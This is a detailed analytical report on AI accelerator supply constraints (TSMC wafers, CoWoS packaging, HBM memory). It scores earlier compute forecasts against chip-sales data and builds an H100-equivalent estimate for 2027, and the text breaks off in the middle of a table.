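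The four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They used roughly 560,000 packaging wafers for 383,000 logic wafers, or about 1.5 per logic wafer. At the same ratio, the accelerator wafers in the central estimates would need 1.1 million packaging wafers in 2026 and 1.8 million in 2027, about 90% of each year's capacity in the table.

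Accelerators also share that capacity with other chips. *谁在抢CoWoS？* (华尔街见闻) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia's Vera processors alone will need more than 100,000 CoWoS wafers, and Nvidia's network switches use the process too. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects processors to increase AMD's CoWoS use in 2027. Very little capacity remains after these uses.

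Morgan Stanley forecasts demand for 1.38 million wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027, 15% and 35% above the capacity estimates, which suggests a real packaging shortage. But customers can't use packaging without dies to put in it, and demand forecasts change quickly. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* reproduces a Morgan Stanley table from about the end of 2025 with demand of only 1 million wafers for 2026.

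Customers also have alternatives to TSMC for packaging. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC has passed CoWoS work to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, and that Nvidia had Amkor package H200s meant for China. Intel's EMIB is another option. TrendForce expects the shortage to ease slightly in 2027 as TSMC expands and these companies take more orders.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

Memory makers build HBM from DRAM, the working memory of computers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, and to rise further with HBM4E.

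Part of the difference comes from the space each HBM die needs for thousands of vertical connections and a much wider interface. Stacking also wastes good dies, since one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 92% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 89% of twelve-layer stacks. Google's TPU v8AX and Amazon's Trainium3 are both moving from eight layers to twelve.

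Each new accelerator also tends to carry more memory. The last column divides the amount by the chip's H100e rating.

| Accelerator | HBM (gigabytes) | Gigabytes per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 80 |
| B200 | 192 | 77 |
| B300 | 288 | 115 |
| Rubin | 288 | 33 |

Rubin provides much more 8-bit computing power than Blackwell with the same amount of memory, so the switch to Rubin reduces the effect of a memory shortage on total output measured in H100e. This may be temporary, because Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the next version, to carry about four times as much memory as Rubin.

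### Memory supply in 2027

鲍's *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄* reports that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have already allocated all of their 2027 DRAM and HBM, and that buyers typically got 60–70% of what they wanted. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that SK hynix's long-term contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

New factories will add little before 2028. Micron's first new factory in Idaho will start processing wafers only around mid-2027, according to *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin* (Sean, 2026). If it took five months to turn those wafers into finished accelerators, as Epoch AI assumes for Chinese HBM, the first accelerators would appear around the end of 2027.

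The faster route is to make HBM on lines that now produce ordinary DRAM. In March, Chiam and colleagues warned that memory makers no longer had a reason to do this, because the shortage had made ordinary DRAM about as profitable as HBM. The team expected AI companies to have to pay more for HBM in the 2027 contracts. TrendForce likewise forecasts that the average HBM price will rise 122%, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. That would raise the cost of 288 gigabytes from about $3,800 to about $8,500.

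A 25% fall in phone and computer shipments would free enough wafer capacity to supply only about 27% of 2026's HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that such a fall would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, nearly 80% of that demand, but HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per bit. In the 10–15% decline that they consider most likely, the freed capacity would supply 11–16% of HBM demand.

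### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the main limit around the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share fell to 83% in the second quarter and was 84% in the fourth. These figures combine two versions of the process. Supply of CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed tight while chips packaged with the older CoWoS-S piled up in inventory.

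Memory supply tightened over the same months. The four designers' share of HBM spending rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 97% a year later, and averaged about 90% for 2025. Nvidia's share rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, mainly because the B300 carries so much memory.

These shares can be misleading measures of scarcity. Chinese companies were stockpiling the 36% of HBM that the four designers didn't buy in late 2024, before US export controls took effect, so it wasn't idle. The 97% may exaggerate how much memory went into chips, since it includes stock that Nvidia bought before it was needed. Epoch AI considers its quarterly figures fragile and its annual totals more reliable.

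Wafer supply became a constraint when the main accelerators moved to 3 nm at nearly the same time. In January 2026, TSMC's management said its own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In March, Chiam and colleagues described 3 nm capacity as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, with memory next and packaging easing. They said TSMC plans its packaging around the number of 3 nm wafers it can make, since packaging lines would stand idle without dies. Packaging can therefore seem full even when it isn't the underlying limit.

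### Which input is tightest in late 2026?

Supply estimates for 2026 can't show whether memory or wafers limit output more. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply HBM demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes, and the table uses that as the supply, which may be too high. As before, the table shows how many accelerators each input would allow if every accelerator had two full-size dies and 288 gigabytes of memory. These counts are for comparing the inputs, not forecasting production, because real accelerators vary in size and memory.

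| Input | Estimated supply in 2026 | Accelerators it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers used for accelerators | 0.75 million | 11–14 million (at die yields of 50–67%) |
| HBM | 4.3 billion gigabytes | 15 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 1.2 million | 19 million |

Prices suggest that memory limits output more than wafers or packaging do. HBM prices are expected to rise 122%, compared with a reported 15% for 3 nm wafers and the 20% that TSMC is reportedly considering for CoWoS packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). TSMC often charges less than customers would pay, so the comparison overstates how much scarcer memory is, but memory is probably still the tightest limit.

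Nvidia's decisions are stronger evidence. It originally wanted HBM4 that ran at about 11 gigabits per second per connection, which memory makers struggled to produce with acceptable yields. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that Nvidia then cut Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13% so that more memory would qualify. Companies seldom weaken their main product unless they badly need the part. In November, Parekh's *AI* (2026) quoted a report that TSMC was drawing up plans to make advanced memory at Nvidia's request, though such a project could not supply any in time for 2027.

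The reported shortfalls also suggest that memory limits output more than wafers do. SK hynix said in October that requests for HBM were more than twice what it could supply, while analysts put demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers at 30–50% above supply. But customers who fear a shortage often order the same part from several suppliers, and 鲍 reports the analyst Jay Goldberg's warning that such orders vanish once supply improves. These duplicate orders probably inflate the HBM figure more, because HBM has three main suppliers and advanced wafers effectively have one.

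Others disagree about the order. *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is* (Chuang 2026) had already put memory first in July. That month, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was answering a question about competition from Intel's packaging, so he had a reason to stress demand for TSMC's. In September, Chen said 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply. In October, Wei said the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

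Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis had ranked 3 nm wafers as the top constraint in March, but at a conference in October he emphasized others. 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析* reports that he listed substrates, the board-like bases under finished packages, among the most critical constraints because their Japanese makers have been cautious about expanding. It adds that memory came up in the discussion as another major constraint. None of the estimates above includes substrates, so the true limit could be lower than all three.

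### What memory would allow in 2027

The 1.2 million accelerator wafers in the central estimate for 2027 would supply dies for 18 to 24 million accelerators of the two-die design, depending on yield. At 288 gigabytes each, these accelerators would need 5.1 to 6.8 billion gigabytes of HBM, 18% to 58% more than the estimate for 2026.

Memory makers could probably increase HBM output by 18% by converting existing lines. HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM bits in Chiam and colleagues' figures, but for 22–28% of DRAM wafers if each bit takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of conventional DRAM. An 18% increase would use another 4–5% of today's DRAM wafers, and a 58% increase another 13–16%. The larger increase would take a lot of conventional DRAM away from phones, computers and ordinary servers, and AI servers need it too. Each Vera processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes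 of it, three times as much as its predecessor.

A memory shortage is more likely to lower the top of a wafer-based forecast range than the bottom, because if die yields on 3 nm are good, some finished dies may have to wait for memory. With poor yields, fewer accelerators need memory and wafers remain the limit.

Analysts disagree about how long the shortage will last. According to 鲍, Ben Bajarin expects 2027 to be the tightest year, because new factories and packaging lines take 24 to 36 months to build and qualify. He expects demand to exceed supply by only 5–10% in 2028. Goldberg thinks the capacity arriving that year could cause a glut.

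### From finished wafer to sold accelerator

Some chips sold in 2027 will come from wafers finished before 2027, because the lag between a finished logic wafer and the sale is about 10 weeks. Epoch AI assumes that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale, with a plausible range of 6 to 10. HBM has the same 8-week lag because the packager attaches it at that stage, although buyers may have acquired it months earlier.

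With a 10-week lag, the accelerators sold in 2027 use wafers completed between late October 2026 and late October 2027. When production is growing, that earlier window contains fewer wafers than the calendar year. If output grows steadily by a factor *g* each year and the lag is *w* weeks, then

$$\text{wafers behind the year's sales} = \text{wafers completed in the year} \times g^{-w/52}$$

The central estimate for accelerator wafers grows by a factor of 1.6 from 2026 to 2027. With that growth, a 10-week lag reduces the 2027 figure by 9%, from 1.2 million to 1.1 million. The plausible range for logic is 8 to 14 weeks, which gives a reduction of 7% to 12%.

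The effect is larger in H100e because the chips are also getting faster. If the computing power of each year's output tripled, a 10-week lag would lower the total by 19%. If a forecast of wafers completed in 2027 is compared with that year's sales without adjusting for the lag, it will seem too high even if every other number is right.

Capacity figures also need care, because Epoch AI counts wafers and packaging at different stages of production. It counts logic wafers when TSMC ships them, since it derives wafer supply from revenue, but counts packaging when a chip enters the packaging line, since the supply figure is that line's capacity.

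### Power limits installation

Electricity and data-centre space determine how soon buyers can switch chips on, but they don't limit production, because TSMC can finish an accelerator whether or not a building is ready for it. Alderson estimates that even in ideal conditions, a chip takes at least a month to come online after leaving TSMC. He argues that power will determine how quickly the 2026 chips come online, and cites reports of leaks and overheating in the liquid cooling of early GB200 systems as another cause of delay.

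Patel considers power easier to work around than chip supply, because data centres can install their own gas turbines, engines or fuel cells. 李 reports Patel's estimate that nearly 50 gigawatts of data centres will be under construction worldwide in 2027. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 350,000 Rubins per gigawatt, they could hold about 18 million, but much of that capacity won't be finished that year.

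A long delay in installation could eventually reduce production, because buyers with chips in storage would order fewer. Financing problems could also reduce orders. Some smaller cloud companies now pay close to 15% on unsecured bonds, and they struggle to fund new sites without a long-term commitment from a larger customer. TSMC's own checks on American data centres found construction and power on track as of October, according to 张, so neither problem seems likely to reduce TSMC's 2027 wafer orders much.

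## How well have earlier forecasts done?

The most detailed earlier forecast was about a fifth too low in its first year. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted world production of 11 million H100e that year, and later sales data point to about 14 million. Dean also thought wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production over the following three years, but nine months later TSMC called its own wafer supply the main bottleneck.

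Two older forecasts extend to 2030 and 2043, so it is too early to give them a final score. However, analysts have since estimated several of the quantities the forecasts used as inputs.

### Three forecasts and their inputs

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest on when AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps and got a 0.4% chance of this by 2043. They gave 46% to one of the steps, a massive increase in chip and electricity production. They estimated that about 2 million 5 nm wafers were supplied each year and that Nvidia used perhaps 0.5% of them. Reallocating existing wafers could therefore raise AI chip output about 100-fold without new factories.

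In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. It assumed production of 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, growth of 5–20% a year, and about 20% of wafers going to data-centre GPUs. Its median estimate was 100 million H100e for a single training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. This estimate already allows for competition between laboratories and for the chips that serve existing models.

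Dean wrote the third forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean calculated the forecast's H100e totals by multiplying the area of AI chips produced, measured in H100-sized chips, by the average performance of that area relative to an H100.

| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area (H100-sized chips) | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
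| Performance for the same area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Production (H100e) | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at end of year (H100e) | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

Chip area grows about 1.65-fold a year in this forecast, the rate at which Dean expected packaging and HBM to expand. Performance grows 1.35-fold a year, in line with its historical trend. For 2027, however, Dean used 2.4 instead of the trend's 2.2 because the scenario has AI companies automating the design of specialised chips.

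### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Epoch AI's sales database is the best available yardstick. Because its Nvidia figures start from money rather than wafers, it can test a wafer forecast without assuming the answer. For Nvidia the calculation is

$$\text{GPUs sold} = \frac{\text{compute revenue} \times \text{hardware share} \times \text{model's share of hardware revenue}}{\text{average price}}$$

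Nvidia reports its compute revenue every quarter. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware, divides it among GPU models using executives' comments to investors, and takes prices from press and analyst reports. For example, Nvidia had $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending January 2025. Epoch AI prices a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000, which gives a range of 262,000 to 333,000 GPUs. The middle of the price range gives about 300,000 GPUs, or 750,000 H100e.

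The price per GPU is hard to estimate because Nvidia sells some GPUs alone and others inside complete servers. Part of its compute revenue therefore comes from other components, and dividing all of it by the price of a bare GPU would overestimate the number of GPUs. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for this.

The figures for AMD also come from revenue. For Google, Epoch AI estimates what the company pays Broadcom for TPUs and divides that by a price per chip, estimated from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some Trainium2 volumes, and the figures for Huawei combine outside analysts' estimates.

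### How accurate the sales data are

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided one direct check. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The model's total number of GPUs is only 2% too low because the two errors nearly cancel, but its total in H100e is about 7% too low because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s.

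This check is not fully independent, because the Hopper estimate partly reflects Huang's number. In January, Epoch AI found a bug that had made Nvidia's prices too high in its model (Epoch AI, 2026). Fixing the bug pushed the estimated number of Hoppers above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI moved its price assumptions back up and ended with almost the same count.

Revisions for other companies have been much larger. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after adopting Amazon's own disclosures. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% but its chip count by only 5%, because it had concluded that Google moved to newer models faster than it first assumed.

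The published uncertainty also varies by chip. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, the 90% interval for sales of Nvidia's B200 in early 2025 runs from 444,000 to 609,000, roughly 16% either side of the median. For Google's TPU v7 in its first quarter on sale, the upper bound is more than three times the lower bound. The table gives no interval for Trainium2.

Dean's forecast of a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 was too low, although it looked too high against the first data released in 2026. In January, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a stock of more than 15 million, but its Nvidia figures stopped in October. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the stock at about 16 million at the end of September and 20 million at the end of December.

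### Production and stock against the forecast

Epoch AI's quarterly medians add up to 5.3 million H100e for 2024 and 9.7 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses the same unit, lists 4.5 million for the fourth quarter, including 2.96 million from Nvidia. The later cut to the Trainium2 figures removes about 0.1 million from 2024 and 0.5 million from 2025.

| | Dean | From the sales data | Dean's error |
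|---|---|---|---|
| Production in 2024 | 5 million | 5.2 million | −4% |
| Production in 2025 | 11 million | 13.7 million | −20% |
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.8 million | +25% |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | −10% |

Two other statements by Epoch AI support the 13.7 million. It estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, and tripling to 20 million means adding 13.3 million. It also says that new computing power in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, which gives 14 million.

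Uncertainty in the data is too small to explain the forecast's error. If sales of every Nvidia and Google chip had been at the bottom of their 90% intervals all year, production would still have been about 11.6 million. If Nvidia shipped 3 million Blackwells by October, as Huang's disclosure suggests, the year's total was closer to 15 million.

A fair test also asks whether the detailed method beat a simple one. Sales by Nvidia and Google, the only two companies that Epoch AI's data cover for 2023, grew 3.1-fold in H100e from 2023 to 2024. Applying the same growth to the next year would have given about 16 million for 2025, nearly a fifth too high. Dean's breakdown into area and performance was therefore about as accurate as extending the trend, with the error in the opposite direction. (Nobody could have run this comparison in April 2025, since Epoch AI had not yet published the data.)

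The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a line to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The January estimate includes 2023, when growth reached roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Extending the two rates from 2025 gives 45 million and 34 million H100e for 2026.

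Dean modelled TSMC rather than adding up every foundry, which reduced accuracy only slightly. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei supplied the equivalent of 132,000 H100s, or 3% of the total in Voronoi's chart.

### Wafer supply grew faster than anyone assumed

Dean expected leading-edge capacity to grow about 15% a year, and Epoch AI expected 5–20%. TSMC's leading-edge output grew 53% in 2025 and, on the central estimate, another 38% in 2026. That is slightly more than a doubling over two years, whereas growth of 15% a year would have added about a third.

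Part of the gap comes from treating capacity and output as the same thing. Dean cited reports that TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. Filling such a line raises its output by 43% without new machines. TSMC puts growth in its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity at 25% a year. That exceeds both forecasts but is much closer to them than the growth in output is. Rising wafer prices may also have inflated the output estimates.

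Earlier forecasts were more accurate about starting levels than about growth rates. TSMC's 2.2 million leading-edge wafers in 2024 equal 187,000 a month, near the middle of Epoch AI's range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figure of 2 million 5 nm wafers a year was about 30% above TSMC's 2024 shipments from that family, an error that hardly affects an argument about a 100-fold increase.

### AI's share was roughly right

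Nvidia sold about 247,000 Hopper GPUs in the first half of 2023, including versions for China. At that pace, with 39 working GPUs per wafer, it needed about 12,700 wafers a year, or 0.6% of 2 million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of 0.5% was therefore good when they made it.

The estimate was soon out of date. By 2025 Nvidia used about 283,000 leading-edge wafers, 28 times the 10,000 that the paper's figures imply. The paper had allowed two decades for growth of this kind. It also described a need for 100,000 wafers as easy to meet, and the four largest AI chip designers passed that level by 2024, when they used 177,000. The paper judged a need for a billion wafers nearly impossible to meet. At the rate expected for 2027, TSMC would take more than 160 years to make that many.

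Dean estimated that accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023. He calculated that the share would not exceed about 40% by 2027 even if AI chip production doubled every year. The central estimate for 2027 is now 19%, about half his upper limit.

His forecast still implied too few AI wafers. Nine million H100-sized chips would need about 230,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimates that designers used 383,000 in 2025. Some of those wafers became chips sold in 2026, so the gap overstates the error. The wafer estimate comes from the same sales data as the production score, so it can't confirm that score.

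### Performance depended on the number format

Dean's forecast of performance per unit of die area had only a small error for 2025. Nvidia's sales that year come to 8.9 million H100e from an area equal to about 7.8 million H100 dies, if each Blackwell die measures 830 mm². That is 1.14 H100e per H100-sized die, compared with Dean's 1.22. The H20, the slowed-down chip for China, accounts for the whole difference, since the ratio without it is 1.22.

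If other companies' chips had the same ratio as Nvidia's, the world produced the equivalent of 12 million H100-sized chips in 2025, which would make Dean's forecast of 9 million 25% too low. His performance figure was 7% too high, which partly offset the silicon error and left his production forecast 20% too low.

The forecast for Rubin is harder to score because the result depends on the number format. Dean expected each Rubin GPU to be 2.4 times as fast as a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. He assumed a 1.2-fold increase in die area, a 1.7-fold gain from the 3 nm process and a 1.1-fold gain from everything else, although these factors multiply to 2.2. His figure for the new process was close to the actual 1.6-fold increase in transistors. But Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as a GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic, so Dean was too optimistic in the format he used. He was too pessimistic in 8-bit, the format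 that defines H100e, where Rubin is 3.5 times as fast.

The choice of unit matters even more for running models (inference). Dean called processing performance "a strong proxy" for inference as well as training. But the stock of processing performance grows 2.25-fold a year in his figures, while Li found that capacity for running AI agents grows 4.6-fold a year.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that hardware would become no more than about 100 times as efficient within 15 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would improve 64-fold in 15 years, so their limit still looks reasonable.

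### The bottleneck moved sooner than expected

Dean and Epoch AI both identified packaging and HBM as the limits on production, and they were right about 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint by the end of 2025, when a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years.

Dean's growth forecasts for CoWoS and HBM were also fairly accurate. He expected both to roughly double each year, before allowing for harder manufacturing. CoWoS output grew about 2.2-fold in 2025 and 1.8-fold in 2026. HBM supply probably grew more slowly, by about 1.7-fold in 2026, though that figure is based on rough estimates.

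It was a mistake to infer from AI's small share of leading-edge wafers that supply would stay plentiful, because other customers had already reserved most of those wafers. Wafers became scarce when accelerators used only about 16% of TSMC's leading-edge output. The same problem weakens the 100-fold estimate from 2023, since a 100-fold rise from 0.5% would take half of all the wafers.

Dean did expect wafers to limit chip production eventually. He thought that after 2027 they would slow its growth from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. He was therefore wrong mainly about the timing, by around two years.

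Demand probably explains much of that error. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, and he cited TSMC's forecast of 50% annual growth in AI demand as a reason to think the company would expand packaging cautiously. In May, Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. Because spending was higher than either Dean or TSMC had expected, even a wafer supply that doubled in two years was too small.

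Epoch AI predicted in a 2024 study that electricity would limit training runs before chip production did. So far chips have been harder to get than power, but the prediction was for 2030 and the order could still change.

### Where errors cancelled

Dean's forecast of the AI chip stock at the end of 2025 was 10% too low, half the percentage error in his production forecast. His stock at the start of the year was 1.7 million H100e too high, which offset more than half of the 2.7 million H100e shortfall in his production forecast. He also subtracted about 1.5 million old chips as retired, which Epoch AI still counts. The starting excess goes back to his 2023 figures, which gave Google and other companies 800,000 H100e. Epoch AI's data show about 200,000 for Google, and the other companies probably had too few to make up the difference.

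Epoch AI's 2024 inputs also partly offset each other when applied to 2026. Growing TSMC's actual 2024 output by 20% a year, the top of the assumed range, gives 3.2 million wafers, 31% below the central estimate of 4.7 million. But the assumed AI share of 20% is higher than the estimated 16%, so accelerator wafers come to 650,000, only 14% below the estimate of 750,000. Epoch AI probably meant the 20% share to apply later than 2026.

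Errors like these don't cancel for long. By 2027, the same growth rate gives 3.9 million wafers and the fixed share gives 780,000 for accelerators, 35% below the central estimate of 1.2 million. The fixed share is no longer too high, so it no longer offsets the underestimate of total wafers.

The study's low figure of 28 working H100 dies per wafer would push the answer down further.

### What 2026 sales suggest so far

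Dean forecast 25 million H100e for 2026, and Nvidia alone may nearly match that. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e this year. Dean and Epoch AI both define H100e using operations multiplied by bits, so the two figures are directly comparable.

Google's shipments through Broadcom reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter, double the second quarter's. Google would add 6 million to the world total for the year if it shipped as much in the first quarter as in the second, and ships as much in the fourth as in the third. AMD, Amazon and Huawei would add more than 2 million even at their late-2025 pace. The world total would then be about 31 million, making Dean's forecast 20% too low for a second year.

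The total in 8-bit operations is less certain because it depends on how many Rubins Nvidia ships. In April, TrendForce (2026) cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments this year from 29% to 22%, with Blackwell above 70% and the Hopper family at 7%. With that mix, 5.9 million GPUs provide 22 million H100e. If Nvidia shipped no Rubins, the total would be about 15 million. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July, so reaching 22% would require Rubin shipments to rise very steeply in the last months of the year.

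Adding the other companies gives 23 to 30 million H100e for the world. Extending You's 2.5-fold trend gives 34 million, which may be too high because the trend could be slowing, at least until Rubin ships in large numbers. Dean's 25 million is in the lower part of these estimates. His performance figure for the year, 1.64, would be right for Nvidia if Rubins made up about 13% of its shipments.

These estimates put the world's stock at 43 to 54 million H100e by the end of 2026, above Dean's forecast of 40 million. Reaching his forecast of 100 million by the end of 2027 would then require production of 46 to 57 million in 2027, less than the 60 million he predicted.

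The 2030 forecast of 100 million H100e was for one training run, so it can't be compared directly with the world's stock. Epoch AI assumed that a single company could gather 10–40% of the supply, which implies 250 million to 1 billion H100e worldwide. To reach that range from 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock would have to grow 1.7- to 2.2-fold a year for five years, well below its threefold growth in 2025.

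OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so it would need nearly 60 times as much to reach the median. Its computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and three more years at that pace would be enough. Epoch AI doubts that the leading laboratories can sustain this growth, because they would soon be using most of the world's AI chips and could then grow only as fast as total production.

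## How many H100-equivalents does the method give for 2027?

The method gives about 87 million H100e for accelerators delivered in 2027, roughly three times the likely total for 2026. A reasonable range, allowing for limited memory supply, is 55 to 110 million. Nvidia's Rubin accounts for two thirds of the central figure, so the forecast depends heavily on TSMC's yield for one large 3 nm die.

### Reproducing 2025

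The four largest US designers used about 383,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025, including 283,000 by Nvidia. About 35,000 of Nvidia's wafers went into the H20s it wrote off and the H200s it still held at the end of the year, leaving 248,000 for chips it could sell. The 10-week lag between wafer and sale reduces the count by 14%. Nvidia's mix of chips that year averaged 44.5 H100e per wafer at a 67% die yield. This estimate applies the same rate to the other designers, whose die sizes are mostly unpublished.

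$$\text{Nvidia: } 248{,}000 \times 0.86 \times 44.5 = 9.5 \text{ million H100e}$$

$$\text{Google, Amazon and AMD: } 100{,}000 \times 0.86 \times 44.5 = 3.8 \text{ million H100e}$$

Huawei adds 0.5 million, for a total of 13.8 million, compared with 13.7 million in the sales data. The totals are this close partly because two errors offset each other. The estimate for Nvidia is 7% too high, and the estimate for the other three is 11% too low. Including unsold chips would raise the total to 15.2 million.

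The wafer counts also come from Epoch AI's sales figures, so the comparison tests only the steps after the wafer count: dies per wafer, yields and chip speeds. Those steps seem sound for the 5 nm family, but this isn't yet established for 3 nm.

### The method's error in 2026

The central estimate for 2026 is 750,000 accelerator wafers, or 660,000 after the lag. TSMC doesn't publish how it divides its 3 nm wafers among accelerator designers, so the split below is an assumption, chosen partly to fit Google's known shipments.

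The calculation uses a 50% yield for large 3 nm dies instead of the 67% used for the 5 nm family. SemiAnalysis's example of wafers released by phone makers implied a yield of about 50% for Google's TPU v7 and a lower yield for Rubin.

| Chip family in 2026 | Wafers | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators | H100e each | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (5 nm family) | 220,000 | 19.2 | 4.2 million | 2.5 | 10.6 million |
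| Nvidia Rubin (3 nm) | 100,000 | 14.3 | 1.4 million | 8.8 | 12.6 million |
| Google TPU (3 nm) | 200,000 | 13.6 | 2.7 million | 2.4 | 6.5 million |
| Amazon Trainium3 (3 nm) | 90,000 | 13.6 | 1.2 million | 1.3 | 1.6 million |
| AMD and others (3 nm) | 50,000 | 13.6 | 0.7 million | 2.5 | 1.7 million |

Including 0.9 million from Huawei, the total is 34 million H100e. Sales so far suggest 23 to 30 million, and most of the difference is due to Rubin.

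Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the first in which it sold Vera Rubin systems. These systems, which combine Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs, brought in $20 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the whole fiscal year is about $67,000 for each of the 5.9 million GPUs that Epoch AI expects. At that rate, $20 billion is about 300,000 Rubins. If Rubin revenue doubles in the following quarter, Nvidia will have sold about 700,000 by the end of December, half the number in the table. Rubin systems probably cost more than the average, which would make the true number even smaller.

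Using 700,000 Rubins reduces the 2026 total to 27.5 million H100e, so the method overestimated it by 23%. The missing Rubins could be finished dies waiting for memory or assembly, in which case Nvidia will sell them in 2027, adding up to 6 million H100e to that year's total. Or TSMC may have made fewer Rubin wafers than assumed. The 2027 forecast excludes the missing Rubins because public data doesn't show which explanation is correct.

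### The central case for 2027

The calculation starts from 6.1 million leading-edge wafers at TSMC. The assumptions in the 3 nm row are that AI takes 86% of output and that half of those wafers carry accelerator dies.

| Process | Wafers completed in 2027 | Accelerators' share | Accelerator wafers | Behind 2027 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm family | 2.7 million | 4% | 0.12 million | 0.13 million |
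| 3 nm | 2.4 million | 43% | 1.03 million | 0.91 million |
| 2 nm | 1.0 million | 3% | 0.03 million | 0.03 million |
| Total | 6.1 million | 19% | 1.18 million | 1.07 million |

The last column applies the 10-week lag. It lowers the 3 nm figure because output is growing, and slightly raises the 5 nm figure because Blackwell production is winding down.

In the central case, Nvidia gets half of the 3 nm accelerator wafers. Nvidia used about three quarters of all accelerator wafers in 2025. Under the split assumed above, its share fell to just under half in 2026, when Google and Amazon moved to 3 nm before Nvidia did.

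| Chip family in 2027 | Wafers | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators | H100e each | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin (3 nm) | 460,000 | 14.3 | 6.6 million | 8.8 | 57.9 million |
| Google TPU (3 nm) | 280,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 million | 3.5 | 13.3 million |
| Amazon Trainium3 (3 nm) | 110,000 | 13.6 | 1.5 million | 1.3 | 1.9 million |
| Meta, Microsoft and others (3 nm) | 60,000 | 13.6 | 0.8 million | 2.5 | 2.0 million |
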